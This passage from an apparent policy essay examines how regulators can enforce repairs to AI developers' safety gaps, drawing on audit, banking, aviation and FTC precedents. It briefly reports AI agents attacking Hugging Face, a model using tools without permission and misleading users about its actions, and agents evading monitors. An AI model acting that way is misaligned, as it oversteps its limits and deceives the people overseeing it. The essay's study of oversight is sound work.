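PwC's method helps explain how an assessor could miss a problem of this size. PwC examined an assertion by Facebook's management that the controls were effective, a standard type of engagement for accountants that tends to limit the assessor to the company's own description of its controls. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had given app developers access to user data without screening them, relying on their agreement to its terms. An assessor could confirm that developers had agreed without learning what they did with the data.

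The FTC's 2019 order, which came with a $5 billion penalty, changed the assessor's job in several ways:

- The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions.
- It must identify gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme.
- It reports every quarter to a privacy committee of the board.
- The FTC can remove the assessor as well as approve it.
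- Facebook may not misrepresent facts to the assessor.

The new assessor did find more. In 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme, and that their breadth and significance posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC cited these findings to support a proposal for tighter restrictions, which the company, by then called Meta, contested. With only one company and two assessors to compare, we can't be sure that the new rules made the difference, and the public scandal alone would have made any later assessor more careful. But the change is in the expected direction, and it happened even though the company still paid for the assessment.

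### The Gujarat experiment

Much stronger evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid private auditors who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put about half under different rules:

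- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the factory no longer controlled the money.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (back-checks).
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

The old system was close to useless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors were inventing numbers so that factories would pass.

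Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful only at the factories with the new rules, so the old problem was unlikely to be lack of skill or a few dishonest people. The auditors measured correctly when their income no longer depended on pleasing the factory.

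The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, as measured in a separate survey that didn't rely on the auditors' readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which fits the regulator's habit of keeping its heaviest penalties for extreme cases. Honest reports might therefore have had less effect without a regulator willing to act on them.

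The researchers introduced the rules together, so we don't know how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. An AI regulator that copied only the cheapest part might not get the full effect.

### Who should choose and pay the checker?

The developer should pay for the check, but it shouldn't choose the checker or control the fee. A regulator could keep a list of qualified assessors and assign one to each repair, after giving the developer a chance to raise conflicts of interest. Developers would pay into a pool that covers the assessors' fees, and the regulator would set each fee before anyone knows the result. For a serious gap, the original auditor could do the first retest because it can do it fastest. The regulator would then send a different team to recheck a random sample of closed findings, and give less work to assessors whose verdicts often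 failed the recheck.

Donor funding solves only part of the problem. According to its *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors and other backers committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. METR therefore doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it needs OpenAI's permission to come back, and a company that disliked one report could invite a different evaluator next time. If a regulator assigned the evaluator, METR wouldn't face that pressure.

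The most serious objection to assigning assessors at random is that there are too few of them. Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same measurements. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier developer's monitoring, they specialise in different things, and their independence varies. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A random draw might also pick a team that doesn't understand the system. For now, a regulator would probably have to choose assessors by expertise and avoid using the same one for a developer too many times in a row.

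Repairs to AI systems are also harder to measure than chimney smoke, because good researchers may disagree about whether a monitor is adequate, while engineers using the same instrument should get similar smoke readings. Back-checks would work best on repairs with a countable result, such as the share of agent traffic that reaches the monitor. For other repairs, a second team could at least repeat the first team's tests and report where its judgement differs.

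Assessors can improve on current practice without waiting for a law by asking for the right to retest by a fixed date and for permission to publish how many findings are repaired and verified, repaired according to the developer, or still open. Attackers would learn almost nothing from this count. In METR and Redwood's October summary, every patch OpenAI reported would have been counted as repaired according to the developer.

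## What can a regulator do when remediation is slow?

When a company is late with a repair, a regulator can give it more time, fine it, or restrict what it may do until the repair is finished. The Federal Reserve, the main US supervisor of large banks, in effect gave Silicon Valley Bank more time, and the bank failed in March 2023 with 31 findings unresolved. The Fed stopped Wells Fargo from growing, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited Boeing's production of 737 MAX aircraft. Neither company finished its repairs quickly, but the restrictions limited how far each could expand in the meantime. Similar restrictions on AI developers look feasible, since OpenAI imposed several on itself in 2026.

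### Why repairs run late

Some repairs are slow because they are hard. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set stricter rules for isolating its research systems from the internet. A month later, a significant number of workloads were still switched off because engineers had not finished moving them to the new environments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had plenty of money and strong reasons to hurry. In the running example, a developer might connect three of its four unwatched tools in a week and then find that the monitor can't read the fourth tool's records.

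Other repairs are easy, but no one with authority makes them a priority. The engineers who would do them are also needed for new products, and an open finding doesn't hurt the company until something goes wrong. Companies also put off repairs while they dispute a finding, because the money spent on them would be wasted if the company won. The NRC's rule that a finding counts during an appeal reduces the incentive to wait.

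Supervisors also cause delays by extending deadlines. The company has usually made some progress by the deadline, so one more extension seems reasonable, and escalating means writing a case that colleagues and lawyers will challenge. After a few extensions, the company no longer takes the deadline seriously.

A regulator can find it difficult to tell which of these causes is at work, since a company that has neglected a repair will probably describe it as complicated. The regulator can ask when the work began, how many people are doing it and what they have finished. If the company assigned two engineers and they started last week, technical difficulty probably isn't the cause of the delay.

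### Silicon Valley Bank

When California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on 10 March 2023, the bank had about three times as many open supervisory findings as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure. SVB, which mainly served technology and life-science companies, had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The Fed grades its findings as "matters requiring attention", which come with a time frame for the repair, or "matters requiring immediate attention", which are more serious.

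The Federal Reserve also published the date of each of the 31 findings. Fifteen had been open for more than a year. Five of those 15 were labeled as requiring immediate attention, including one from June 2020 about fixing vulnerabilities.

Six findings from November 2021 concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who withdraw their money. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. Management arranged some extra funding but also made the results look better by switching to less conservative assumptions. The Federal Reserve found that the board often treated supervisory issues as a compliance exercise, and that executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

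#### Why the Fed did not escalate

Supervisors considered downgrading SVB's governance rating in autumn 2021 but decided they lacked the evidence, partly because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. Fed staff in Washington then let them postpone the rating so they could assemble enough support for a downgrade, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

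Under the Fed's rules, SVB's downgrade in August 2022 created a presumption in favour of an informal enforcement action, in this case a memorandum of understanding in which the bank would commit to repairs. In a letter of 17 August, which the Federal Reserve (2023) later released, supervisors told SVB that they would begin this action shortly. But several Fed offices and the state regulator had a say in the text, and they also considered whether upcoming examinations would add anything to it. After more than seven months of work, the memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed.

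The Fed's review calls the Fed's supervision too deliberative and too focused on building consensus and gathering more evidence. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect a memorandum on information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in 2022, so he had some reason to blame his predecessor's policies. The review acknowledges that the root cause of the delays is difficult to establish.

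The US Government Accountability Office also found fault with the Fed's procedures. Its *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that examiners had explained the problems to SVB clearly, but that the Fed's rules on escalation were vague. Examiners were supposed to consider the number of open findings, but the rules didn't specify how many were too many. Fed officials replied that fixed criteria would leave examiners little room for judgement when new risks emerged.

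The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has found a decent compromise. Since August 2023, its examiners have had to consider enforcement when a serious finding is repeated or remains uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. They keep some discretion, but an examiner who thinks enforcement is unnecessary must justify this in writing. GAO reported that the FDIC planned to go further and expect escalation in such cases.

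#### Would faster escalation have helped?

A critic of the Fed's account argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had been assertive enough, but about the wrong risks. On this view, SVB received a long, unprioritised list of findings about processes, and pushing harder on them would not have saved it. Some evidence supports this view. Examiners noted weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on this until November 2022. Rising rates then contributed to the bank's failure.

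The liquidity findings were much more relevant to the bank's failure. One concerned SVB's plan for raising money in an emergency, which the bank struggled to carry out in its last days. In 2022, it had not tested its ability to borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility. The Fed thinks better preparation would probably have made the failure more orderly without preventing it. For AI regulators, the case supports ranking findings by severity as well as enforcing them faster, because a developer with 31 open findings will probably start with the easy ones.

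Silicon Valley Bank also collapsed much faster than its supervisors worked. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and management expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. A repair deadline can't protect anyone from harm that takes a day or two. By OpenAI's account, the attack on Hugging Face was also over before the company knew about it.

### The Wells Fargo asset cap

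Wells Fargo employees had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The Fed responded in February 2018 with an order that, among other things, capped the bank's assets at about $2 trillion (Jarvis and Hill, *Wells Fargo Free To Grow After Fed Ends $2T Asset Cap*, 2025). The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, said the order was meant to ensure that Wells Fargo would not expand before it was ready (quoted in Better Markets, *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo*, 2025).

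The cap had no end date. To have it removed, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete a third-party review of the improvements. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after examining the improvements and the outside assessments and making its own assessment. It kept the rest of the order in force for another nine months. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole action on 5 March 2026, after the bank had completed a second outside review to show that the improvements were effective. The Fed noted that the remediation had "spanned nearly a decade".

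The cap on Wells Fargo stayed in place when the Fed did nothing, so the bank had to come back with evidence. SVB, by contrast, carried on as before while the Fed hesitated. With the cap, the Fed never needed to decide every six months whether to grant another extension. But a regulator can also be slow to lift a restriction that a company no longer deserves, so the company should have a right to a prompt decision once it applies to have it lifted.

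The cap on Wells Fargo's assets still lasted a very long time, seven years and four months. The bank could keep earning money on $2 trillion in assets, so delay was expensive but bearable. It was expensive enough that the bank announced a special award for employees on the day the cap ended (Wells Fargo, 2025). Barr attributed the success to focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). No similar bank had the same problems without a cap, so nobody can tell how much the cap contributed.

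The asset cap also restricted Wells Fargo's size rather than its conduct. In a letter about the cap's removal, House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed later penalties against the bank, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. A restriction on the faulty activity itself would have protected customers more directly.

### The Boeing production cap

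On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four key bolts. The FAA soon limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month, a step that Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025) calls unprecedented.

A six-week FAA audit found multiple cases where Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems had allegedly failed to meet quality-control requirements, such as those for handling and storing parts. At the end of February the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a corrective action plan, and Boeing presented one on 30 May. Boeing had no fixed date for finishing the repairs, but it could not raise production until the FAA was satisfied.

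In October 2025 the FAA raised the 737 Max limit to 42 planes a month. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that it did so after extensive reviews of Boeing's production lines. FAA inspectors stayed in the plants, and the agency said the change would not affect its oversight, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025). Boeing's chief executive had predicted an eventual rate of about 47, according to Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*. Raising a limit in small steps lets a regulator check whether fixes still work at higher output before it allows more.

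It is less clear that the cap put pressure on Boeing in its first year. Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that output in 2024 was well below 38 a month because of investigations and a strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks. Boeing did not reach the limit until the second quarter of 2025, so the cap directly held back production for a few months at most, though it may have affected Boeing's plans earlier. For a limit to have an immediate effect, a regulator would need to set it at or below the company's current level of activity.

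### Six-month assessments and short-lived models

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to report at least every six months, but OpenAI replaces its leading model faster than that. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, and it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If an IVO had reported on Sol on 1 June, its next regular report might not have arrived until 1 December. By then, GPT-6 Astra would have been in use for three months, and GPT-6.1 Astra for one or two if OpenAI had kept to its plan.

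A finding about a process, such as the one on the four unwatched tools, can carry over to the next model, but this is harder for a finding about a model's behaviour. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). If a regulator had issued a finding against GPT-6.1 Astra by name, OpenAI could have retired that version and declared the matter closed.

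Closing a finding because the model has been retired would be premature, because OpenAI may train later models from the same underlying model, and they could inherit the fault. A fault can also return after an improvement. Origo reports that GPT-6 Astra respected more safety restrictions overall than Sol did, but that some measures got worse again in GPT-6.1. A sensible rule would close a finding on a retired model only if its successor passes the test that the old model failed. If the developer has no successor ready, the finding could stay dormant until it does.

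The regulator would need a single list that tracks each finding from one model to the next. In November 2024, GAO criticised the FDIC for having no central system to track its recommendations to banks, which limited the FDIC's ability to spot risks emerging across several banks.

### Restrictions that would suit AI developers

#### Deadlines tied to the next model

A regulator could require a developer to repair a serious gap before starting its next large training run, giving staff a more capable model, or releasing one. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to internal use, and another before external release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The regulator would add the condition that the developer has resolved every serious audit finding.

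In the running example, staff could keep using the current model but would not get the next one until all four tools reached the monitor. This creates the same incentive as Cantwell's audits before release, but it also works for internal use. A developer that is slow to build its next model would have more time to fix the gaps, while the risk stays roughly constant.

The developer might try to avoid the deadline by calling a new model a minor update, so the rule would have to define a new model by something measurable, such as the computing power added in training or a jump in test results. The rule also needs a calendar date as a backstop, because a developer with no new model planned for a year could otherwise leave the tools unwatched for that long. As a release approaches, whoever tests the repair will face more pressure to pass it.

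#### Limits on internal use

The most precise restriction is to forbid use of the faulty system until it is fixed, as the FRONTIER Act would allow in an emergency. If staff can't do without the four tools, the regulator could instead cap use at its present level, as the Fed did with Wells Fargo's assets.

Suppose staff send 100 million requests a month through the unmonitored tools, and the volume doubles every three months. If the repair takes six months, about 1.3 billion requests go unmonitored. Freezing usage at its current level reduces this to 600 million, and banning the tools reduces it to zero. A freeze also burdens the developer more each month, because staff demand keeps growing while the limit stays fixed.

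Checking compliance with a freeze should be fairly easy if the developer already logs requests for billing or capacity planning. Stopping staff from moving the same work to another tool would be harder, so the freeze should cover any unmonitored route to the model.

#### Restrictions graded by severity

US banking law already has a scale of this kind, called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, and requires harsher measures as capital shrinks, up to closure. Its weakness is that it relies mainly on capital. SVB's supervisors still gave its capital the top rating in August 2022. GAO has asked Congress to consider adding triggers based on other signs of trouble, such as poor management. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had already required the Fed to write early-intervention rules for large bank holding companies, based on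 more than capital. The Fed proposed rules in 2012 but never finalized them.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of capital, so a scale would have to rely on facts that an assessor can observe. It might look like this:

| Finding | Restriction until the repair | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's records of what it monitors are incomplete | None, unless it misses the repair date | Complete records |
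| Four internal tools run without a monitor | No use of frontier models through those tools | A retest shows that their traffic reaches the monitor |
| Agents can evade the monitor in many tools | No increase in the number of agents, and no more capable model for staff | An outside team tries the known evasions and some new ones, and the monitor catches them |
| The developer cannot contain its agents during tests | No training, testing or use of the model with tools, except for the repair itself | A new outside team tests the containment, and the regulator approves a gradual restart |

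If the developer missed a repair deadline, the finding would move down one row. This would give even a minor finding some force without a heavy penalty at the start.

#### Extensions only for a stated cause

A developer that needs more time should have to ask before the deadline and show what it has done so far. A short list of acceptable reasons, like the one used in college accreditation, would help. It could include a supplier's failure or a new fault that engineers found during the repair. Officials who decide against escalating would have to write down why, as they do at the FDIC.

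The interim restriction should stay in place during an extension. The regulator can then allow more time much more safely, and a developer can admit that a repair is difficult. The regulator also needs a firm rule for plans that fail. Under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a regulator can require a bank that misses certain safety standards to file a plan. If the bank does not materially carry out the plan, the regulator must order it to correct the deficiency. The FRONTIER Act has no such step for AI developers.

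### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI companies might object that nobody can switch off part of a research operation without stopping all of it. OpenAI did so repeatedly in 2026:

| When | What OpenAI stopped or withheld | Terms for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face attack | Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | OpenAI judged each workload separately |
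| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Move to new, better isolated environments |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs and tests that gave more evidence of alignment |
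| Late September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI took the August measures on Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for models at that level, even if the company has no plan to release them. OpenAI continued some Astra training and testing where it met the new requirements, and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

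OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at the company, said the model did not meet the required standard for staying within its instructions and permissions, according to Origo. The decision is useful evidence because the product was finished and had a planned launch, which is when a company is most tempted to accept a weak repair.

These cases show that a developer can stop particular kinds of work within days and restart them in stages. They are weaker evidence about long restrictions. The best-documented pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it held back the next version. OpenAI also chose the measures itself, and may have avoided those that would have hurt it most.

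OpenAI set the terms for lifting every one of these restrictions. In September it said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported, but outsiders can't check whether a company is confident. Inside OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Wells Fargo, by contrast, had to satisfy an outside reviewer and then the Fed. A regulator could adopt OpenAI's restrictions almost unchanged but have someone outside the company decide when to lift them.

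### Should the regulator stop the activity first?

A regulator that finds a serious gap can let the activity continue during the repair or stop it until the developer has fixed the gap. The main argument for stopping it is that AI systems can do harm within hours, while even a fast repair takes days. The developer also knows far better than any official how long the repair should take, so a regulator that sets a deadline has to guess what is fair. Stopping the activity avoids that guess and gives the developer a reason to assign enough engineers.

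Stopping is expensive and disruptive, however. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A halt can even delay safety research, since people who study a model's faults need to run it. Regulators can reduce the disruption by exempting repair work and restricting only the affected tools or runs. If a narrow restriction is still very disruptive, the developer probably relies heavily on the faulty system, which also makes it riskier to leave running.

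The auditor may also be wrong, and the developer would then have lost weeks of work for nothing. A regulator can limit the damage by making the first restriction short, holding a hearing within days, and extending the restriction only after proving its case.

OpenAI accepts some false alarms in its own system. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't conclusively rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. SVB's supervisors, by contrast, let the bank continue while they collected more proof.

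A mistaken pause does little harm if it lasts an hour but could do a great deal if it lasts as long as the June suspension of Anthropic's models. The standard of proof should therefore rise with the length and breadth of the restriction. A judge's approval, which Anthropic's draft bill would require, makes sense for halting a whole model but would be too slow for switching off one internal tool.

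The hardest objection is that a restricted developer's rivals can continue. Wells Fargo's competitors could keep growing while it could not, but that mostly hurt its shareholders. If a careful AI developer has to stop and a careless one overtakes it, everybody may be less safe. Applying the same rules to all developers solves this within one country, because each can avoid a restriction by making its repairs. Banning four unmonitored tools would also hardly change who is ahead.

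That answer is weaker for a long halt in training, since a US regulator has no power over a Chinese developer's training runs. OpenAI has promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop, but governments have not agreed on any. Until they do, regulators would have good reason to prefer narrow restrictions and to reserve long halts for developers that can't contain their models. OpenAI was able to pause for two weeks and withhold a release while its competitors carried on, but a company with less money or a smaller lead might find the same measures much harder to bear.

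## Can a vague safety standard be enforced?

A regulator can often use a vague standard to find a company at fault, but a court may refuse to enforce a repair order that only repeats the vague words. In 2018, an appeals court threw out an FTC order for this reason, because it told a company to make its data security "reasonable". AI safety rules have the same weakness and two others. Developers write many of the standards themselves and can rewrite them. And when the US government suspended Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, nobody seemed to know what standard they had to meet. Clearer wording helps only with vagueness, since a developer can still delete a precise promise.

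### Fair notice and the LabMD case

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires the government to give people fair notice of the conduct it will punish, whether the penalty is civil or criminal. A developer facing $1 million a day for lacking "appropriate" monitoring could argue that nobody had told it what was appropriate.

A law can use general words and still give fair notice, and courts regularly decide whether somebody was negligent. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel group Wyndham over "unfair" data security, and rejected the company's argument that it had lacked fair notice. It is harder to turn a general word into an order that a court can enforce.

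The billing manager at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file of patients' personal information, and an outside firm downloaded the file. The FTC decided that LabMD's data security as a whole was unfair. It ordered the company, which had by then stopped operating, to set up and maintain for at least 20 years a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

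The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018) assumes for the sake of argument that LabMD had broken the law, and asks only whether the order was enforceable. The judges imagined what would happen if the FTC tried:

1. The FTC complains that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, "x", and is therefore not reasonably designed.
2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x. The FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees.
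3. The order doesn't mention x, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them. The FTC needs clear and convincing evidence of a violation, so it loses.
4. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could come back for "y" and then "z", and the court would end up managing the company's security.

At the time, violating an FTC order could cost up to $41,484 a day. The court held that penalties for disobeying an order this imprecise could deny a company due process, and it vacated the order.

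An order to "maintain appropriate monitoring of internal use" would probably fail in the same way. The developer's expert would testify that checking a tenth of agent traffic is appropriate, the regulator's expert would want all of it checked, and the order wouldn't settle the matter.

The court also suggested that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it might have obtained a narrow order requiring the company to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. Instead, the FTC used that one incident to challenge the company's whole security programme. An AI regulator that finds four unmonitored tools will be tempted to do the same, especially if it suspects that the developer's other controls are poor.

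The decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and the court didn't decide whether the word "unfair" is itself too vague. A regulator can therefore still rely on a broad standard for its finding, as long as the order that follows is specific.

#### More specific orders

The FTC had changed its approach by 2019. In a blog post, it cited the LabMD decision and a December 2018 public hearing as reasons for improving its data security orders. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Cyber Alert* (2020), which reviews seven of the new orders, also discusses the decision's influence.

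The seven orders, against companies including the credit bureau Equifax and the device maker D-Link, still require a comprehensive security programme. They add specific safeguards against the problems in each complaint, such as encryption, access controls, software patching or yearly staff training. Like the 2019 Facebook order, they make assessors gather their own evidence, and they require senior officers to certify compliance every year.

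The specific safeguards in such an order mostly protect against a repeat of the last failure. If a company doesn't encrypt its data, the FTC can cite the specific requirement the company violated. If the company encrypts everything but leaves a vulnerability that nobody foresaw, the FTC has to rely on the general part of the order and could face the same difficulty as in LabMD.

### Two phrases in the FRONTIER Act

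The FRONTIER Act would require compliance auditors to report whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and to describe any "material deviations." The U.S. House text doesn't define either term. If a developer promised to monitor all internal traffic but monitored 94 percent, one auditor might report substantial compliance and another a material deviation.

The vague phrase affects enforcement less than it affects what the public and the government learn. The developer's penalty depends on whether it complied with its framework, and 94 percent is a breach whatever the auditor calls it. Congress could fix the reporting problem by requiring auditors to list every deviation they find and its size.

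The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but this test is hard to apply. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent. One IVO could estimate 1 percent and pass the model while another estimates 3 percent and fails it, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which estimate is right.

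The definition could also excuse gaps that are easy to close. Connecting the four unmonitored tools might reduce the chance of catastrophe from 1.1 percent to 1 percent. The model would pass either way, so an IVO that read the definition literally might have no deficiency to report, even if the repair would take only a week. The definition also allows more carelessness for more useful models. A better test would be whether the developer has taken every precaution whose burden is small compared with the risk it removes.

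The first fair-notice challenge to this phrase might come from an assessor (IVO), because an IVO can lose its licence over unacceptable mitigation, while the developer faces no penalty for it. The Under Secretary could reduce the risk of a challenge through the rules on minimum assessment standards that the bill requires.

### When the developer writes the standard

#### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

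OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the company's first model to reach "High" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

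Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring the safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over extended periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model.

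That report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, weakens the company's defence. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. Its internal monitoring also ran only after the fact, so OpenAI did not consider it adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. However, OpenAI had no evidence that the model was inclined to misbehave, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

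Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical newsletter piece from Model Republic, notes that the safety report's introduction mentions activating the associated safeguards, while page 29 includes an admission that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

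California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The question came up again in July, when experts doubted whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The state's November lawsuit relies mainly on older laws, so it may never resolve what the framework meant in February. No court appears to have ruled on either reading.

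If the Attorney General sued for a penalty, OpenAI could argue that it lacked fair notice because the text was ambiguous. This would be an odd defense, since the fair notice doctrine protects people from commands that somebody else wrote badly, and OpenAI wrote this text itself. In contract law, a court may read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. A legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, at least where the developer had time to fix the wording before it released the model.

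Such a rule would need an exception for honest mistakes that the developer corrects before relying on them. Otherwise developers would publish shorter and emptier frameworks to avoid being held to mistakes in their own wording.

#### Anthropic's pause commitment

In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It openly changed this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

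The argument for the change is that less careful companies might overtake Anthropic if it stopped alone. Critics of voluntary frameworks had anticipated this. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) objected to a clause in an earlier version of the policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without them. He found the clause understandable given the competition, but argued that competing companies should never have the discretion to abandon vital safeguards.

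The new condition is also harder to audit. Under the old pledge, an auditor had to judge whether safeguards were adequate and then check whether development had stopped. Under the new one, the auditor would also need to know how large a lead counts as "significant" and how far ahead Anthropic is. Anthropic's lead depends partly on rivals' unreleased models.

Under SB 53, OpenAI could owe a penalty if it released a model based on an interpretation of its framework that the text didn't support, whereas Anthropic could remove a major commitment by publishing the new text with a justification. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly, but the public can lose the same protection either way.

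### When the regulator has not stated the standard

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up an officially voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Later that month, his administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. It then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies, according to the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *What Should Be Done*.

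The author's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. Without a standard, officials would keep refusing approval because they had no way to tell whether a model was safe enough. The author doubted that officials could write a good standard soon, since few had experience with frontier AI and staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, had reportedly been under a stop-work order. Even a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September.

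This is one commentator's account, and officials may have had criteria they kept secret. The author has written about policy from inside the Trump White House and says the essay doesn't represent OpenAI's views. But the author thinks the government was right to worry about catastrophic risks, so the criticism isn't a general objection to regulation.

The suspension of Anthropic's models lasted nearly three weeks. According to the essay, developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. If that period is four months, three weeks is about a sixth of it. A developer could spend those weeks on the repair if it knew what test it had to meet. Otherwise, it has to guess which change will satisfy officials, and it may spend the time lobbying them instead.

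The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by requiring each emergency order to state the criteria for ending it. The Secretary of Commerce would have to lift the order once the developer met them. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if the government tried to do so another way.

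Two loopholes remain. Officials might give a different reason for a restriction, such as export control, and argue that the procedure doesn't apply. The bill also requires a technical assessment before the Secretary makes the finding needed for a final order, but only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods. A Secretary who never publishes any would have more freedom, so the bill creates an incentive not to publish them.

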